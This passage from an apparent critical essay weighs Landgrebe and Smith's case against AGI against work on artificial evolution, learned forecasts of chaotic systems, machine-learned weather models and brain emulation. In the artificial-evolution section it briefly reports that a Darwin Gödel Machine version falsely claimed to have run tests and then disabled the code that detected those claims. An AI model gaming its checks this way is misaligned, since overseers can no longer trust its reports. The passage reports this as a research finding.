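Whether a phase space is constant depends on the level of description. A computer with 16 gigabytes of memory has 128 billion bits and therefore 2^(128 billion) possible states. This number never changes, and the states include every program that would fit, even those nobody has written yet. If we instead describe what the programs do, new variables can appear. A simulation that starts with one self-copying program may later contain parasites, and we then need a variable for their number. The same is true of the fish and its swim bladder.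 Landgrebe and Smith contrast the machine's bits with the organism's functions, so the difference they find comes at least partly from describing the two at different levels.

Their claim about artefacts is also doubtful outside computing. Biologists have synthesised a bacterial genome, put it into an existing cell and cut the genome down to fewer than 500 genes. In 2023 Roy Moger-Reischer, Jay Lennon and colleagues reported that after evolving for 2,000 generations, these cells had regained the fitness they lost when the other genes were removed. Landgrebe and Smith could say that the biologists modified a living thing and didn't engineer one from scratch. They could also refuse to call anything that evolves a machine. That would protect the book's title only by definition, and it would give no reason to think that people can't start an evolutionary process that leads to intelligence. Schulz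 and Hastings don't show that such a process would produce intelligence in a useful amount of time, and they say that its low probability doesn't concern them.

### What artificial evolution has produced

People imagined evolving machines long before they could build them. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018) quotes Samuel Butler's 1863 suggestion that human beings were creating their own successors. Around 1990, the ecologist Thomas Ray simulated evolution on a computer in a system called Tierra. He wrote one 80-instruction program that copied itself, and allowed occasional copying errors. Parasites of only 45 instructions soon appeared, which reproduced by using their neighbours' copying code, followed by programs that resisted them.

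Avida, a descendant of Tierra, let biologists study how complex abilities evolve. In 2003 Richard Lenski and colleagues rewarded its digital organisms for performing logical operations on numbers. The hardest operation needed at least 19 correct instructions. It evolved in 23 of 50 populations when simpler operations were also rewarded, but in none of 50 when it was the only one rewarded. The hardest operation evolved by building on simpler ones, as new organs build on earlier ones in the examples of Longo and colleagues.

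Roli and colleagues say that simulations like these always get stuck at some level of complexity. They add that the digital organisms never do anything that wasn't implicit in the simulation from the start, since an organism in Avida can use a new food source only if the programmers made that possible. But everything that happens in a simulation is implicit in its rules and inputs, so by this standard no result could count as new, however surprising or useful. Their claim that the simulations always get stuck is more informative, because it could turn out to be false.

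At least one simulation is a partial exception. Alastair Channon found that evolution in Geb, a simulated world of creatures with small neural networks, passed a standard statistical test for open-endedness. In 2019 he reported that the complexity of the most complex individual kept rising if he increased both the size of the world and the maximum brain size. But it rose only logarithmically, so each equal increase in complexity required another doubling. At that rate, no computer could evolve Geb's creatures into anything like an animal.

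Scale could explain much of the gap between artificial and natural evolution. Lenski's populations had 3,600 digital organisms each, while the Earth has roughly 10^30 bacteria and similar microbes, which have been evolving for more than 3 billion years. The simulated worlds also contain far fewer things to eat, avoid or use. Roli and colleagues attribute the gap to a lack of real agency. Either explanation fits the results, and nobody can run a simulation as large as the biosphere to find out which is right.

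Researchers have recently made evolutionary search much more productive by letting language models propose the changes. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve used this approach to find a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm. People chose the problem, and a program checked every candidate. The same year, Jenny Zhang and colleagues built the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding program that edits its own code and keeps an archive of earlier versions to build on. Its score on a set of real software problems rose from 20% to 50%. When the researchers asked it to stop falsely claiming to have run tests, one version scored well by disabling the code that detected those claims.

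Both systems start from language models trained on human writing, so they don't show that evolution in a computer can produce intelligence from nothing. They also search for better solutions to a fixed task, whereas Longo and colleagues describe open-ended change. Akarsh Kumar and colleagues came closer to that in *Digital Red Queen* (2026), where a language model evolved programs for Core War, a game in which programs fight for control of a simulated computer's memory. Each new program had to beat all its predecessors. The programs became better at fighting human-written opponents they had not faced before. But programs from separate runs also became more alike in behaviour, whereas natural evolution has produced an enormous variety of organisms.

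## Experiments on predicting chaotic systems with learned models

According to premise B1, we can't emulate a system's behaviour in software without a mathematical model that predicts it. Simulated chaotic systems are good for testing this because an experimenter can generate data from known equations, give a learning program only the data, and compare its forecasts with what the equations produce.

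### Reservoir computing

A standard test case is the system that Edward Lorenz published in 1963 as a much simplified model of a fluid heated from below:

dx/dt = 10(y − x), dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y, dz/dt = xy − 8z/3.

Its trajectories never repeat, but nearly all of them settle into the same butterfly-shaped region of the phase space, called an *attractor*.

Pathak, Lu and colleagues (2017), in *Using Machine Learning to Replicate Chaotic Attractors and Calculate Lyapunov Exponents*, recorded *x*, *y* and *z* at 5,000 successive moments and tried to continue the series with a method called *reservoir computing*. The reservoir is a network of 300 nodes with random connections that never change. Each node holds a number, and at every time step the network computes new ones:

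r(t + Δt) = tanh[A·r(t) + W·u(t)].

Here *r* is the list of node values, *u* is the latest measurement of *x*, *y* and *z*, and A and W contain the random connection strengths. The function tanh maps each result to a value between −1 and 1. The new values depend partly on the old ones, so the network retains traces of earlier measurements.

Training changes only the output weights. A single linear regression finds the weights that best predict the next measurement from the node values, so training doesn't require many rounds of small adjustments. To make a forecast, the researchers stop supplying measurements and feed each prediction back in as the next input. The reservoir can run this way for as long as they like.

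The reservoir's forecast stayed close to the true Lorenz trajectory for about 7 units of time, or roughly 6 Lyapunov times (a Lyapunov time is the time in which a small error grows by a factor of about 2.7). The two then separated, as they must in a chaotic system, but the reservoir's output still behaved like the Lorenz system. When Pathak and colleagues plotted each peak of *z* against the next, the reservoir's points lay on top of the true ones throughout the run of 1,000 time units. The reservoir's largest Lyapunov exponent was 0.90, compared with the true value of 0.91.

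Researchers call the first kind of success predicting the *weather* and the second predicting the *climate*, even when the system has nothing to do with the atmosphere. A reservoir can do one without the other. With a different setting for how strongly its nodes affect one another, the same network forecast the Lorenz system well in the short term but then fell into a regular cycle, with every peak of *z* at about 30. Pathak and colleagues say that such failures are usually easy to notice, and that one can check for them by comparing the reservoir's long-run statistics with those of the training data. As with Simon's hurricanes, predicting the climate in this sense matters more for AGI.

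Pathak and colleagues call their method "model-free" because they do not give it a model of how the data arose. The trained reservoir is still an implicit model, but they did not have to build Lorenz's equations into it.

### Larger systems

Lorenz's system has only three variables. The Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which describes an unsteady flame front, is harder to predict because it has a value *y* at every point along a line:

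∂y/∂t = −y·∂y/∂x − ∂²y/∂x² − ∂⁴y/∂x⁴.

The attractor has a dimension of about 15 on a line of length 60, compared with about 2 for the Lorenz attractor. A single reservoir of 9,000 nodes predicted this system for about 5 Lyapunov times and then reproduced its long-run statistics.

Longer lines need larger reservoirs, and a single reservoir soon requires too much computation. Pathak, Hunt and colleagues (2018), in *Model-Free Prediction of Large Spatiotemporally Chaotic Systems from Data*, therefore divided a line of length 200 among 64 reservoirs. Each reservoir predicted 8 neighbouring grid points, using the values at those points and at 6 more on either side. Together they gave good forecasts for about 8 Lyapunov times. Pathak and colleagues then started the true equation from the reservoirs' slightly inaccurate first state. Its forecast lasted only a little longer, so knowing the equation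 would have helped very little in this test.

They also extended the line to 1,600, where the attractor has a dimension of 338, by using 512 reservoirs with 2.56 million nodes in total. The forecasts were about as good as before. The method works because each part of a flame front directly affects only its neighbours. It would be harder to apply to brains, where long nerve fibres connect distant regions. *Improving the prediction of spatio-temporal chaos* (2025) combines parallel reservoirs with a compressed description of the system, so that smaller reservoirs are enough. It notes, however, that most tests of reservoir computing still use low-dimensional systems.

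These experiments show that people can predict a chaotic system without explicit equations, so B1 is false for these systems unless it covers models fitted to data.

In two cases the reservoir learned the behaviour in its training data but not the general law, an early sign of a weakness. When the flame-front equation is the same everywhere along the line, each trajectory keeps the average *y* it started with, and a reservoir trained on one trajectory didn't learn what happens at other averages. In another test, Pathak and colleagues trained one reservoir on one part of the line and used copies of it everywhere else. The copies worked when every part of the line obeyed the same rule, but failed when the researchers added a force that varied along the line, even though the force was at most about 3% of the typical rate of change of *y*.

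### Comparing methods on 135 systems

Success on two famous systems might be partly due to the choice of systems. Gilpin (2023), in *Model scale versus domain knowledge in statistical forecasting of chaotic systems*, tested 24 forecasting methods on 135 chaotic systems from fields such as climate science, neuroscience and astrophysics. He trained each method separately on each system, using a history of about 1,000 points, and scored the forecasts in 17 ways.

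The best methods gave usable forecasts for about 14 Lyapunov times on average. In the best example Gilpin highlights, the forecast stayed close to the true trajectory for about 22 Lyapunov times. The target at a 1991 forecasting competition was about 1, and researchers typically managed about 5 before large learning models became common.

Most of the best-performing models were general-purpose networks designed for any kind of sequence, with no built-in assumption that the data came from a dynamical system. Methods with such assumptions built in, including reservoir computers, did better when data or computing power was scarce. Reservoir computers performed nearly as well as the best networks with about a hundredth of the training time.

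Gilpin describes these forecasts as going well beyond the usual limits of predictability. This is possible, but only with a very accurate starting state, because an error that grows at the average rate becomes about 1.2 million times larger over 14 Lyapunov times. Simulated data can be that accurate because they contain no measurement noise.

Gilpin also found that the most chaotic systems weren't reliably the hardest to forecast. The correlation between a system's Lyapunov exponent and the best methods' errors was weak, and it vanished for long forecasts. He suggests that either the methods aren't yet good enough for chaos to be the limiting factor, or other properties of a system matter too. Either way, knowing how chaotic a brain is wouldn't help us much in predicting how well a program could learn its behaviour.

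### Forecasting unfamiliar systems

All these programs were trained on the system they later had to predict. Researchers have since asked whether a program can forecast a system it was not trained on, given only a short recording. Zhang and Gilpin (2024), in *Zero-shot forecasting of chaotic systems*, used Chronos, a network trained on about 100 billion measurements from 42 sources, none of them a chaotic system of this kind. They gave it 512 points from each of the 135 systems, one variable at a time, and left its parameters unchanged. For comparison, they trained other methods from scratch on the same 512 points.

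The larger versions of Chronos beat every specially trained method except a network called NBEATS. Their forecasts were good for up to about 1 Lyapunov time. This is far less than 14, but the task was harder because each forecast used only one of the system's variables, the measurements were further apart and the standard of accuracy was stricter. Chronos also reproduced the shapes of the attractors fairly well after its exact forecasts had failed. However, its performance was fragile. It followed one Lorenz trajectory for more than 3 Lyapunov times, but was much less accurate when the recording began elsewhere on the same attractor.

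Chronos seems to owe much of its success to what Zhang and Gilpin call *context parroting*. It finds an earlier stretch of the recording that resembles the latest one and repeats what followed it. This is sensible when a system keeps returning close to its earlier states. Chronos's forecasts became steadily worse as Zhang and Gilpin made the systems less stationary, which is what Landgrebe and Smith would expect, since the past is a poorer guide to such systems.

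In *Panda*, Lai, Bao and Gilpin (2025) introduced a more specialised network. They started with 129 known chaotic systems and generated about 20,000 new ones by randomly changing the parameters, using one system to drive another, and discarding any result that wasn't chaotic. They trained Panda only on these new systems. They kept 20 of the original systems, and every system derived from those 20, out of the training data, and tested Panda on about 9,300 systems from this reserved group.

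Panda forecast more accurately than Chronos and several other general forecasters, including one with about ten times as many parameters. It also beat a version of Chronos given extra training on the same 20,000 systems. Lai and colleagues then tested Panda on recordings of a real double pendulum, networks of 28 electronic oscillators, and worms crawling on a gel. It beat the retrained Chronos on all three, so its advantage isn't confined to simulations, though its forecasts of the worms weren't necessarily good.

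Panda's errors on unseen systems kept falling as its training data became more varied. Lai and colleagues kept the total amount of data fixed and spread it over more systems, from 156 systems with 128 starting points each to about 20,000 with one each. Although Panda had trained only on systems with three variables, it also outperformed the other methods on the flame-front equation and on the swirling flow behind a cylinder. Smith said at USI that training data must vary about as much as the data a system will receive in use. Panda's results suggest that this is too strict, since a program can apply some of what it learns from simple systems to more complicated ones.

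Panda is weaker over long periods, and its forecasts eventually drift towards the average and stop changing. Lai and colleagues measured the distance between the distributions of predicted and true states, so lower scores are better. Over 512 steps, Panda scored 3.9 and the retrained Chronos scored 4.7, but over 3,584 steps, Panda's 6.4 was slightly worse than Chronos's 6.1.

*True Zero-Shot Inference of Dynamical Systems Preserving Long-Term Statistics* (Hemmer and Durstewitz, 2025) presents DynaMix, a model designed to reproduce a system's long-term statistics rather than to make short forecasts. It combines several small recurrent networks, which feed their own states back in as a reservoir does. Hemmer and Durstewitz tested it on 54 unfamiliar systems, and its forecasts of the next 10 steps were still about as good as those of the strongest competitors. Lai and colleagues acknowledge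 that DynaMix captures long-term geometry better than networks like Panda.

### Basins of attraction

The Lorenz system, as researchers usually set it up, has one attractor, so one long recording shows nearly everything the system does. Many systems have several attractors. The starting states that lead to a particular attractor are its *basin of attraction*. A simple example is

dx/dt = x − x³.

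*x* moves to 1 if it starts above 0 and to −1 if it starts below 0. No trajectory crosses from one side to the other, so this system is non-ergodic in the strict sense, like the bottle of water with a watertight wall.

Suppose we record only trajectories that start above 0. A learner could fit them perfectly with the correct rule, or with one that is the same above 0 but changes to *x* − *x*³/4 below it, which would send every negative *x* to −2 instead of −1. No measurement above 0 can distinguish between these rules, and infinitely many other rules would fit the data just as well.

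Göring, Hess and colleagues proved a general version of this in *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (2024). If a learner can represent any smooth rule and has data from only some of the basins, then infinitely many rules match the data exactly but are badly wrong elsewhere. More data from the same basins can't remove this ambiguity.

They also proved that the problem usually disappears if engineers know the right kind of equation. Suppose we know that the rule in our example has the form a + bx + cx² + dx³, with the same four coefficients for every *x*. Four exact measurements of dx/dt at different positive values of *x* are enough to find the coefficients, and from them we can work out that negative values go to −1. A method called SINDy works this way, choosing a few terms from a list that engineers supply. If the list lacks the cubic term, SINDy fails too.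 Göring and colleagues think that for brains and the climate we usually don't know which terms belong on the list.

A learner might still happen to choose the right rule, so the researchers tested this on the Duffing oscillator, which behaves like a ball rolling with friction in a landscape with two valleys. They trained three common types of learner on four trajectories from one valley, repeating the training 50 times for each type. The learners reproduced the training trajectories well, but none of the types learned to predict what happens in the other valley. When the data came from both valleys, the same types could learn to predict the motion in both.

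Göring and colleagues also took networks that already predicted both valleys correctly and continued to train them on data from only one. The networks' errors in that valley hardly changed, but their errors in the other grew about twentyfold. Göring and colleagues attribute this partly to the training procedure, which tends to move away from solutions that cover both valleys when data from one are missing. They also found that untrained networks usually have a single resting state, so training starts with a bias towards systems with only one attractor.

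This result is the best experimental support for Landgrebe and Smith's argument. The Duffing oscillator has a fixed rule, two variables and noiseless data, yet learned models still failed in the part of its phase space that the data didn't cover. Göring and colleagues expect most complex systems in nature and society to have many attractors. The experiment also supports the view that a correct explicit model can extend to new conditions where an implicit one can't.

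However, the learners failed because they had no data from the second valley, not because the system was non-ergodic. Landgrebe and Smith must therefore rely on their other claim, that no training data could cover enough of human behaviour. A person who had only watched balls in one valley would also lack information about the second. She might guess correctly from experience of other landscapes, and pretraining on many systems could give a program something similar.

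The tests of Chronos and Panda don't show whether a model can forecast a regime other than the one its short recording came from, because the two were always the same. A test of DynaMix comes a little closer. Hemmer and Durstewitz showed it a recording from a two-variable system and asked for forecasts from starting points outside the recorded range. DynaMix did well, but those trajectories approach the same cycle as the recorded one, so the starting points were in a new region of the same basin.

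### Tipping points

A system can also enter a new regime because its conditions change. A lake may stay clear for years as fertiliser slowly accumulates, then turn murky within a season. Such a shift is easier to anticipate than an unseen basin if the system's behaviour changes beforehand. For example, many systems recover more and more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point.

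In 2021 Thomas Bury and colleagues trained a network on simulated series from randomly generated equations, many of which were approaching a tipping point. The network gave better warnings than the standard statistical indicators on several systems outside its training data, including records of abrupt changes in the ancient climate. It could also predict the type of transition, but not exactly what the system would do afterwards.

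The same year, Ling-Wei Kong and colleagues gave a reservoir computer an extra input for the slowly changing condition. They trained it on a few values of that condition at which a simulated chaotic system still worked normally, and it predicted the value at which the system would collapse. It had no training data from the collapsed regime, and extrapolated from how the system's behaviour changed across the values before the collapse.

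Dhruvit Patel and Edward Ott went further in 2022 by trying to predict what a system does after a tipping point, using training data mostly from a restricted region of its phase space. Their programs often succeeded, but failed when the new behaviour was too far from anything in the data. In some of those cases, combining the program with an imperfect scientific model produced useful forecasts that neither could produce alone. Göring and colleagues object that nearly all work of this kind assumes at least some observations from the regime to be predicted, so they don't count it as true generalisation to a new regime.

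### How the test systems differ from a brain

Most of the data in these experiments came from computer simulations of a few equations, so Landgrebe and Smith could deny that the programs had learned a complex system. The recordings of pendulums, circuits and worms are harder to dismiss this way, but they are a small part of the evidence.

Low dimension makes a bigger difference. Context parroting needs an earlier state close to the present one, and close matches quickly become rare as the dimension rises. We need very roughly 10^d earlier states, where *d* is the attractor's dimension, to have a good chance of finding one within a tenth of the attractor's width. For the systems in Gilpin's collection, *d* averages about 2.2, so fewer than 200 states would be enough. For the flame front of length 60, we would need about 10^15. Reservoirs predicted that system using 80,000 time steps, so a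 learner can need far less data than copying does. But Lai and colleagues name their focus on low-dimensional systems as a limitation, and nobody has a comparable figure for the dimension of human behaviour.

Real measurements are also noisy. An error in the starting state of 1% of the signal's size will grow as large as the signal after about ln 100 ≈ 4.6 Lyapunov times, unless the program can use earlier measurements to reduce the noise. Long-run statistics can be less sensitive to noise. When Pathak and colleagues added noise a fifth as large as the signal to the flame-front data, the reservoir still gave good estimates of the positive Lyapunov exponents.

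Finally, the rules in most of these systems stay fixed. Lai and colleagues removed systems from their collection if statistical tests suggested they weren't stationary. Work on tipping points allows conditions to change, but usually along one gradual path that the experimenter has chosen. Landgrebe and Smith's central examples are people who learn new skills and invent new practices, and no experiment with a few fixed equations reproduces that.

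## Machine-learned weather forecasts

Landgrebe and Smith count the weather as a complex system, and in 2023 they called a forecast a partial emulation of it. In 2026 they counted all of inanimate nature as complex and said that mathematical models cannot capture its non-ergodic behaviour. Weather services forecast every day and can soon measure their errors, so we can check this claim against a long record. Since 2022, some of those forecasts have come from programs that are trained on past weather and don't solve the equations of motion.

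### How the two kinds of forecast work

A physics-based forecast starts from an *analysis*, an estimate of the current state of the global atmosphere. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) makes its analysis by combining an earlier short forecast with about 60 million observations from satellites, planes, buoys and ground stations (ECMWF, 2025). Its Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) then solves the equations for air, heat and moisture in short time steps, on a grid with points about 9 km apart. Individual clouds are often too small for the grid, so the IFS uses approximate formulas for their average effect.

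A learned forecaster usually starts from the same kind of analysis, but a neural network takes the place of the equations. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, write its basic step as

x(t + Δt) = NN(x(t)),

where *x* is the state of the atmosphere, NN is the network and Δt is usually between 6 and 24 hours. Training adjusts the parameters to bring the network's output closer to the state that actually followed, using about 40 years of examples. To forecast ten days ahead in six-hour steps, the network runs 40 times, each time taking its own last output as the new input.

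Because nobody measured the whole atmosphere every few hours for 40 years, most of the training examples come from ERA5, a *reanalysis*. ECMWF produced it by running the 2016 version of the IFS over past decades and repeatedly correcting it with observations from the time. So although the network contains no equations of motion, explicit physics helped to produce both its training data and its starting state. Where observations were sparse, the examples depend heavily on the IFS. Landgrebe and Smith could fairly say that such a network depends on an explicit model that people had already built. But several networks now forecast real observations better than the IFS does for many quantities, which they could not do if they had merely copied it.

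### The forecasting record

Google DeepMind's GraphCast, released in December 2022, produced a single forecast at a time. It was more accurate than ECMWF's best single forecast on about 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time. A year later DeepMind introduced GenCast, which produces an ensemble, a set of forecasts whose spread indicates how uncertain the weather is. GenCast beat ECMWF's own ensemble on 97% of 1,320 such combinations, at lead times of up to 15 days.

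ECMWF began running its learned system, the AIFS, as an official service on 25 February 2025. ECMWF reported that the AIFS outperformed physics-based models by up to 20%, including on the tracks of tropical cyclones, and used about a thousandth of the energy. An ensemble version with 51 forecasts followed on 1 July, although ECMWF (2025) still called the physics-based ensemble indispensable for fine detail. *AIFS ENS becomes operational* (Lang and Magnusson) reports that the learned ensemble was up to 25% better for conditions above the surface. It was also better for temperatures near the ground at every lead time, but the physics-based ensemble was better for wind near the ground and temperatures at about 16 km up. The AIFS also produced traces of rain in deserts where none fell.

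ECMWF put a second version of AIFS into service on 12 May 2026, adding forecasts of ocean waves and snow cover (ECMWF, 2026). *Implementation of AIFS v2*, by Clare, Hahner and colleagues, reports errors in wave height around 10% smaller than those of the newly upgraded IFS. The German, Canadian and American weather services now run machine-learned forecasting models too.

Meteorologists often call a forecast skilful for as long as its predicted departures from normal conditions correlate above 0.6 with the actual ones. By this standard, Pangu-Weather, a neural network that Huawei released in 2022, is skilful for 9.3 days when run in 24-hour steps.

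Many researchers had doubted that anyone could forecast the weather from data alone. The simplest method is to find a past day that closely resembles today and forecast whatever happened next, much as Chronos did with chaotic systems. In 1994 Huug van den Dool estimated that we would need about 10^30 years of records to find a close enough match for the whole Northern Hemisphere. The networks manage with 40 years because they don't need a match for the whole hemisphere. They fit a smooth rule for how one state leads to the next, and a storm in one region can help them forecast a similar storm in another. Landgrebe and Smith similarly argue that nobody can collect adequate data on human behaviour, but the weather example shows that the amount of data needed can depend heavily on the method of learning.

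### How small errors grow

In a system like Lorenz's three equations, each tenfold gain in precision extends the forecast by the same amount. The atmosphere is different because it contains motions of many sizes, and errors grow faster in the smaller ones. Suppose an error takes one day to spread from eddies 500 km wide to eddies 1,000 km wide, and that each halving of the size multiplies this time by 0.63, a ratio that follows from Kolmogorov's theory of turbulence. Then even an error that starts in the tiniest eddies reaches the 1,000 km ones within

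1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + … ≈ 2.7 days.

However precise our measurements were, we could not push the forecast of those eddies past this limit. Researchers call this the *real butterfly effect*.

In 2023 Tobias Selz and George Craig tested whether Pangu-Weather reproduces the butterfly effect. They made changes of various sizes to the starting state in both Pangu-Weather and ICON, a physics-based model. The smallest changes grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two in ICON, but slowly in Pangu-Weather, where the growth rate didn't depend on the size of the change. Selz and Craig later found the same failure in learned forecasters of several other designs, including GenCast. If the physics-based simulations are right, using these networks to estimate how far ahead people could ever forecast the weather would give a much too optimistic answer.

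Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace the failure to the training data, which leave out small and fast motions. Huawei had trained four versions of Pangu-Weather, with steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. When Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran the one-hour version continuously, small errors grew almost as they do in ICON, but the forecast was skilful for only 2.0 days instead of 9.3. This comparison alone is not decisive, because the one-hour version takes 24 times as many steps and so has more chances to add errors. But they found the same trade-off in a simulated system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, did not reproduce the butterfly effect but forecast those variables well. A network trained on the full data reproduced a similar effect, but its forecasts were about seven times worse.

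The researchers also trained networks to run the weather backwards. One network predicted the past skilfully for 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days for a matching network that predicted the future, even though small errors should grow very rapidly in a backward simulation. Friction and mixing normally smooth out small differences, but in reverse they would amplify them.

Landgrebe and Smith are right to call such emulations partial, since these networks don't behave like the atmosphere in every respect. But leaving out some of the atmosphere's behavior seems to be one reason the forecasts are good. The network learns the average effect of small motions on large ones without following each small motion and its rapidly growing errors. In Landgrebe and Smith's terms, a model can become more adequate for its purpose while becoming less synoptic.

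### Storms stronger than any in the training data

A harder test is whether a network can forecast events stronger than any in its training data. In 2025, Qiang Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained a version of FourCastNet, Nvidia's learned forecaster, without any tropical cyclones of categories 3 to 5, then tested it on category 5 storms. Removing those storms barely affected its forecasts of ordinary weather, but it could not forecast the category 5 storms accurately because it had not learned from weaker cyclones how strong ones develop.

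Versions trained without the strong cyclones of only one ocean basin did better. They showed some skill in forecasting category 5 storms in that basin, apparently because they had learned from strong storms elsewhere. Sun and colleagues call this *translocation* and found it again in GraphCast's forecast of the April 2024 storm in Dubai, which brought about twice as much rain as any storm in the region in the training data. GraphCast forecast the storm accurately eight days ahead, but similar storms had occurred in other parts of the world.

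Translocation may also explain the AIFS's successful forecast of heavy snow on the American Gulf Coast in January 2025, since heavy snow is common farther north. The AIFS predicted the snow four days ahead, although such an event happens there about once in a hundred years. In *Operational release of AIFS Single 1.0*, Pinnington, Prieto Nemesio and Moldovan of ECMWF took such forecasts as grounds for confidence that the system has learned a representation of atmospheric physics. But the Gulf Coast forecast doesn't show that the AIFS could predict something new to the whole planet.

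In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) compared learned ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based one on real cyclones. FGN, a Google DeepMind model also known as WeatherNext 2, gave better probabilities for a storm's position in about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that they could score. It also placed the strongest winds more accurately, but it underestimated their strength. The training data may be partly responsible, because cyclone winds in ERA5 are themselves too weak. Additional training on ECMWF's more recent analyses, which contain stronger winds, did not remove the bias.

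### Record-breaking heat

In 2026 Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues compared several learned models with ECMWF's physics-based high-resolution forecast on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. The ECMWF forecast was consistently better, and the learned models underestimated how often records would be broken and by how much. Landgrebe and Smith would expect this result.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, object that the comparison was unfair. Most of the learned models in such comparisons produce a single forecast and are trained to minimise its squared error. Suppose there is a 20% chance of 40 °C tomorrow and an 80% chance of 30 °C. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is the average, 32 °C, so a perfectly trained model would never forecast 40 °C here, even though it had taken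 that possibility into account. A run of a physics-based model produces one possible outcome, which may include the record.

Wessel and colleagues therefore compared ensemble forecasts of heat over land in 2022. They counted a temperature as a record if it exceeded every ERA5 temperature from 1979 to 2017 for the same place, month and hour. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's probabilities for records had a mean squared error 24% lower than those of the physics-based ensemble. Depending on the lead time, 39% to 45% of the records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2. After a standard statistical correction, the physics-based ensemble matched WeatherNext 2 on this last measure, but its probabilities were still less accurate.

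The ranking depends partly on which data the forecasts are checked against. Wessel and colleagues mainly used ECMWF's operational analysis. When they used ERA5 instead, the results were mixed, with the physics-based ensemble doing better on some measures. The two datasets contain about 796,000 and 623,000 record-breaking cases for 2022, but only 317,000 appear in both. The learned models again did better when checked against measurements from 5,778 weather stations. For records, WeatherNext 2's error was 10% lower than the physics-based ensemble's at three days ahead and 19% lower at three and a half days, while the error of an operational version of GenCast was 7% and 16% lower.

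Their explanation of the earlier result may also be incomplete. They report that ECMWF's high-resolution run forecast higher temperatures than the ensemble average in more than 80% of record cases. If the run differed from the ensemble's other forecasts only by chance, it would be hotter than average about half the time, so it probably had some real advantage, perhaps its finer grid.

For one year and one variable, these results rebut the claim that learned models are worse at forecasting heat records. They don't overturn the cyclone experiment. A July record in London may be an ordinary temperature in Madrid, and a January record in London would be ordinary there in May. Most of the records in the study could therefore be temperatures that the training data already contained for other places or seasons, whereas Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones from every region. Wessel and colleagues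 say their results leave open whether the models can extrapolate beyond their training data.

### When the starting data changed

ECMWF upgraded the IFS in May 2026, which changed the analyses that learned forecasters start from, most of all over sea ice. This was a distribution shift, even though the atmosphere itself was the same. Landgrebe and Smith say that good test results guarantee nothing under such a shift.

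Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry (2026) tested the effect before the upgrade in *Farewell to the external AI models*. GraphCast, Microsoft's Aurora and the first version of the AIFS all became less accurate, and the AIFS's errors in temperature near the ground rose by up to 20%. Their developers had trained all three models further on ECMWF's recent analyses, which improved their forecasts but made them more sensitive to the exact form of the input. Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet, which had no such training, were hardly affected.

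The engineers recovered most of the lost accuracy by adding five months of data from the upgraded system to the training set. In *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1*, Chantry, Clare and colleagues (2026) found that temperature errors over Arctic sea ice remained 30% larger than before the upgrade when measured against the analysis. But when measured against observations, the new AIFS ensemble was still generally more accurate than the upgraded IFS in the Arctic.

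Landgrebe and Smith were right that earlier success did not guarantee later accuracy, since some models lost accuracy and others did not. But the loss was moderate, the engineers measured it in advance, and retraining on a modest amount of new data removed most of it. People did have to notice the problem and retrain the network, which is a limitation if we want a machine that adapts without help.

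### From weather to behaviour

Learned models now routinely make useful weather forecasts, so the 2026 claim that models cannot capture the behaviour of inanimate nature can be true only if "capture" means something close to "reproduce completely". Simon points out that imperfect models of hurricanes are our best tools for coping with them. If people cope with the help of partial models, then having only partial models doesn't prove that a machine can't cope.

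Landgrebe and Smith can answer that the forecasts are useful for only a week or two and are least reliable for the most extreme events. The time limit is the less serious objection, because chaos also limits physics-based forecasts, and a person doesn't need to know next month's weather to behave intelligently. The failure with cyclones absent from the training data is more serious for a machine that has to respond to new kinds of situations. Physics-based models have an advantage here because they use the same equations for weak and strong storms.

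An AGI would also have to keep behaving sensibly for much longer than ten days, even if nobody could predict exactly what it would do. The closest equivalent in this field is a learned climate model, which has to produce realistic weather for years but doesn't have to match the actual weather on any particular day. Hassanzadeh and colleagues note that such models can closely reproduce key statistics of the physics-based simulations they learned from, but warn that simplified learned models with missing variables have failed to reproduce how a system responds when outside conditions change.

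The weather is easier to learn than human behaviour in at least two ways. Air obeys the same laws in every decade, whereas people invent new practices. Forecasters can also describe the air with the same short list of quantities, such as pressure, temperature, wind and humidity, while much of what matters in a conversation is never recorded. Landgrebe and Smith could therefore accept everything the forecasters have achieved and still doubt that anyone can do the same for a mind. But the forecasts show that people can make useful predictions about a natural system that is chaotic, driven and, by their account, non-ergodic, so they are harder to dismiss as mere mathematics than Pólya's urn.

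## Models fitted to brains and human behaviour

Researchers have also built models of the system that Landgrebe and Smith's argument is about. Some model its mechanism, representing the neurons and connections that produce behaviour, while others model only behaviour and are fitted to what people do, so they need not represent neurons.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes simulation from emulation, much as Rapaport does. A simulation only matches a brain's outputs, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes at some chosen level of detail. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style and opinions well, but it would probably make something up if asked about a childhood memory that the diary doesn't mention.

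### The worm

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a worm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons. In 1986, after some 15 years of work, John White and colleagues published its wiring diagram, which shows about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 direct electrical connections. Sceptics about brain emulation have often pointed out that nobody could turn this diagram into a working simulation of the worm. OpenWorm, a community project that began in 2011, has produced a simulated worm that crawls but does not learn or find its way to food.

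Zanichelli and colleagues blame missing measurements. A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly they affect each other. Researchers had measured only a few of the worm's ion channels, the pores that control a neuron's voltage, and had to borrow the remaining values from other species. Neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they don't touch. In 2023 Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and colleagues stimulated neurons one at a time and measured how signals travelled between 23,433 pairs. The results often differed from what researchers would predict from the wiring, largely because of these chemicals. None of the worm simulations in the 2025 assessment includes them.

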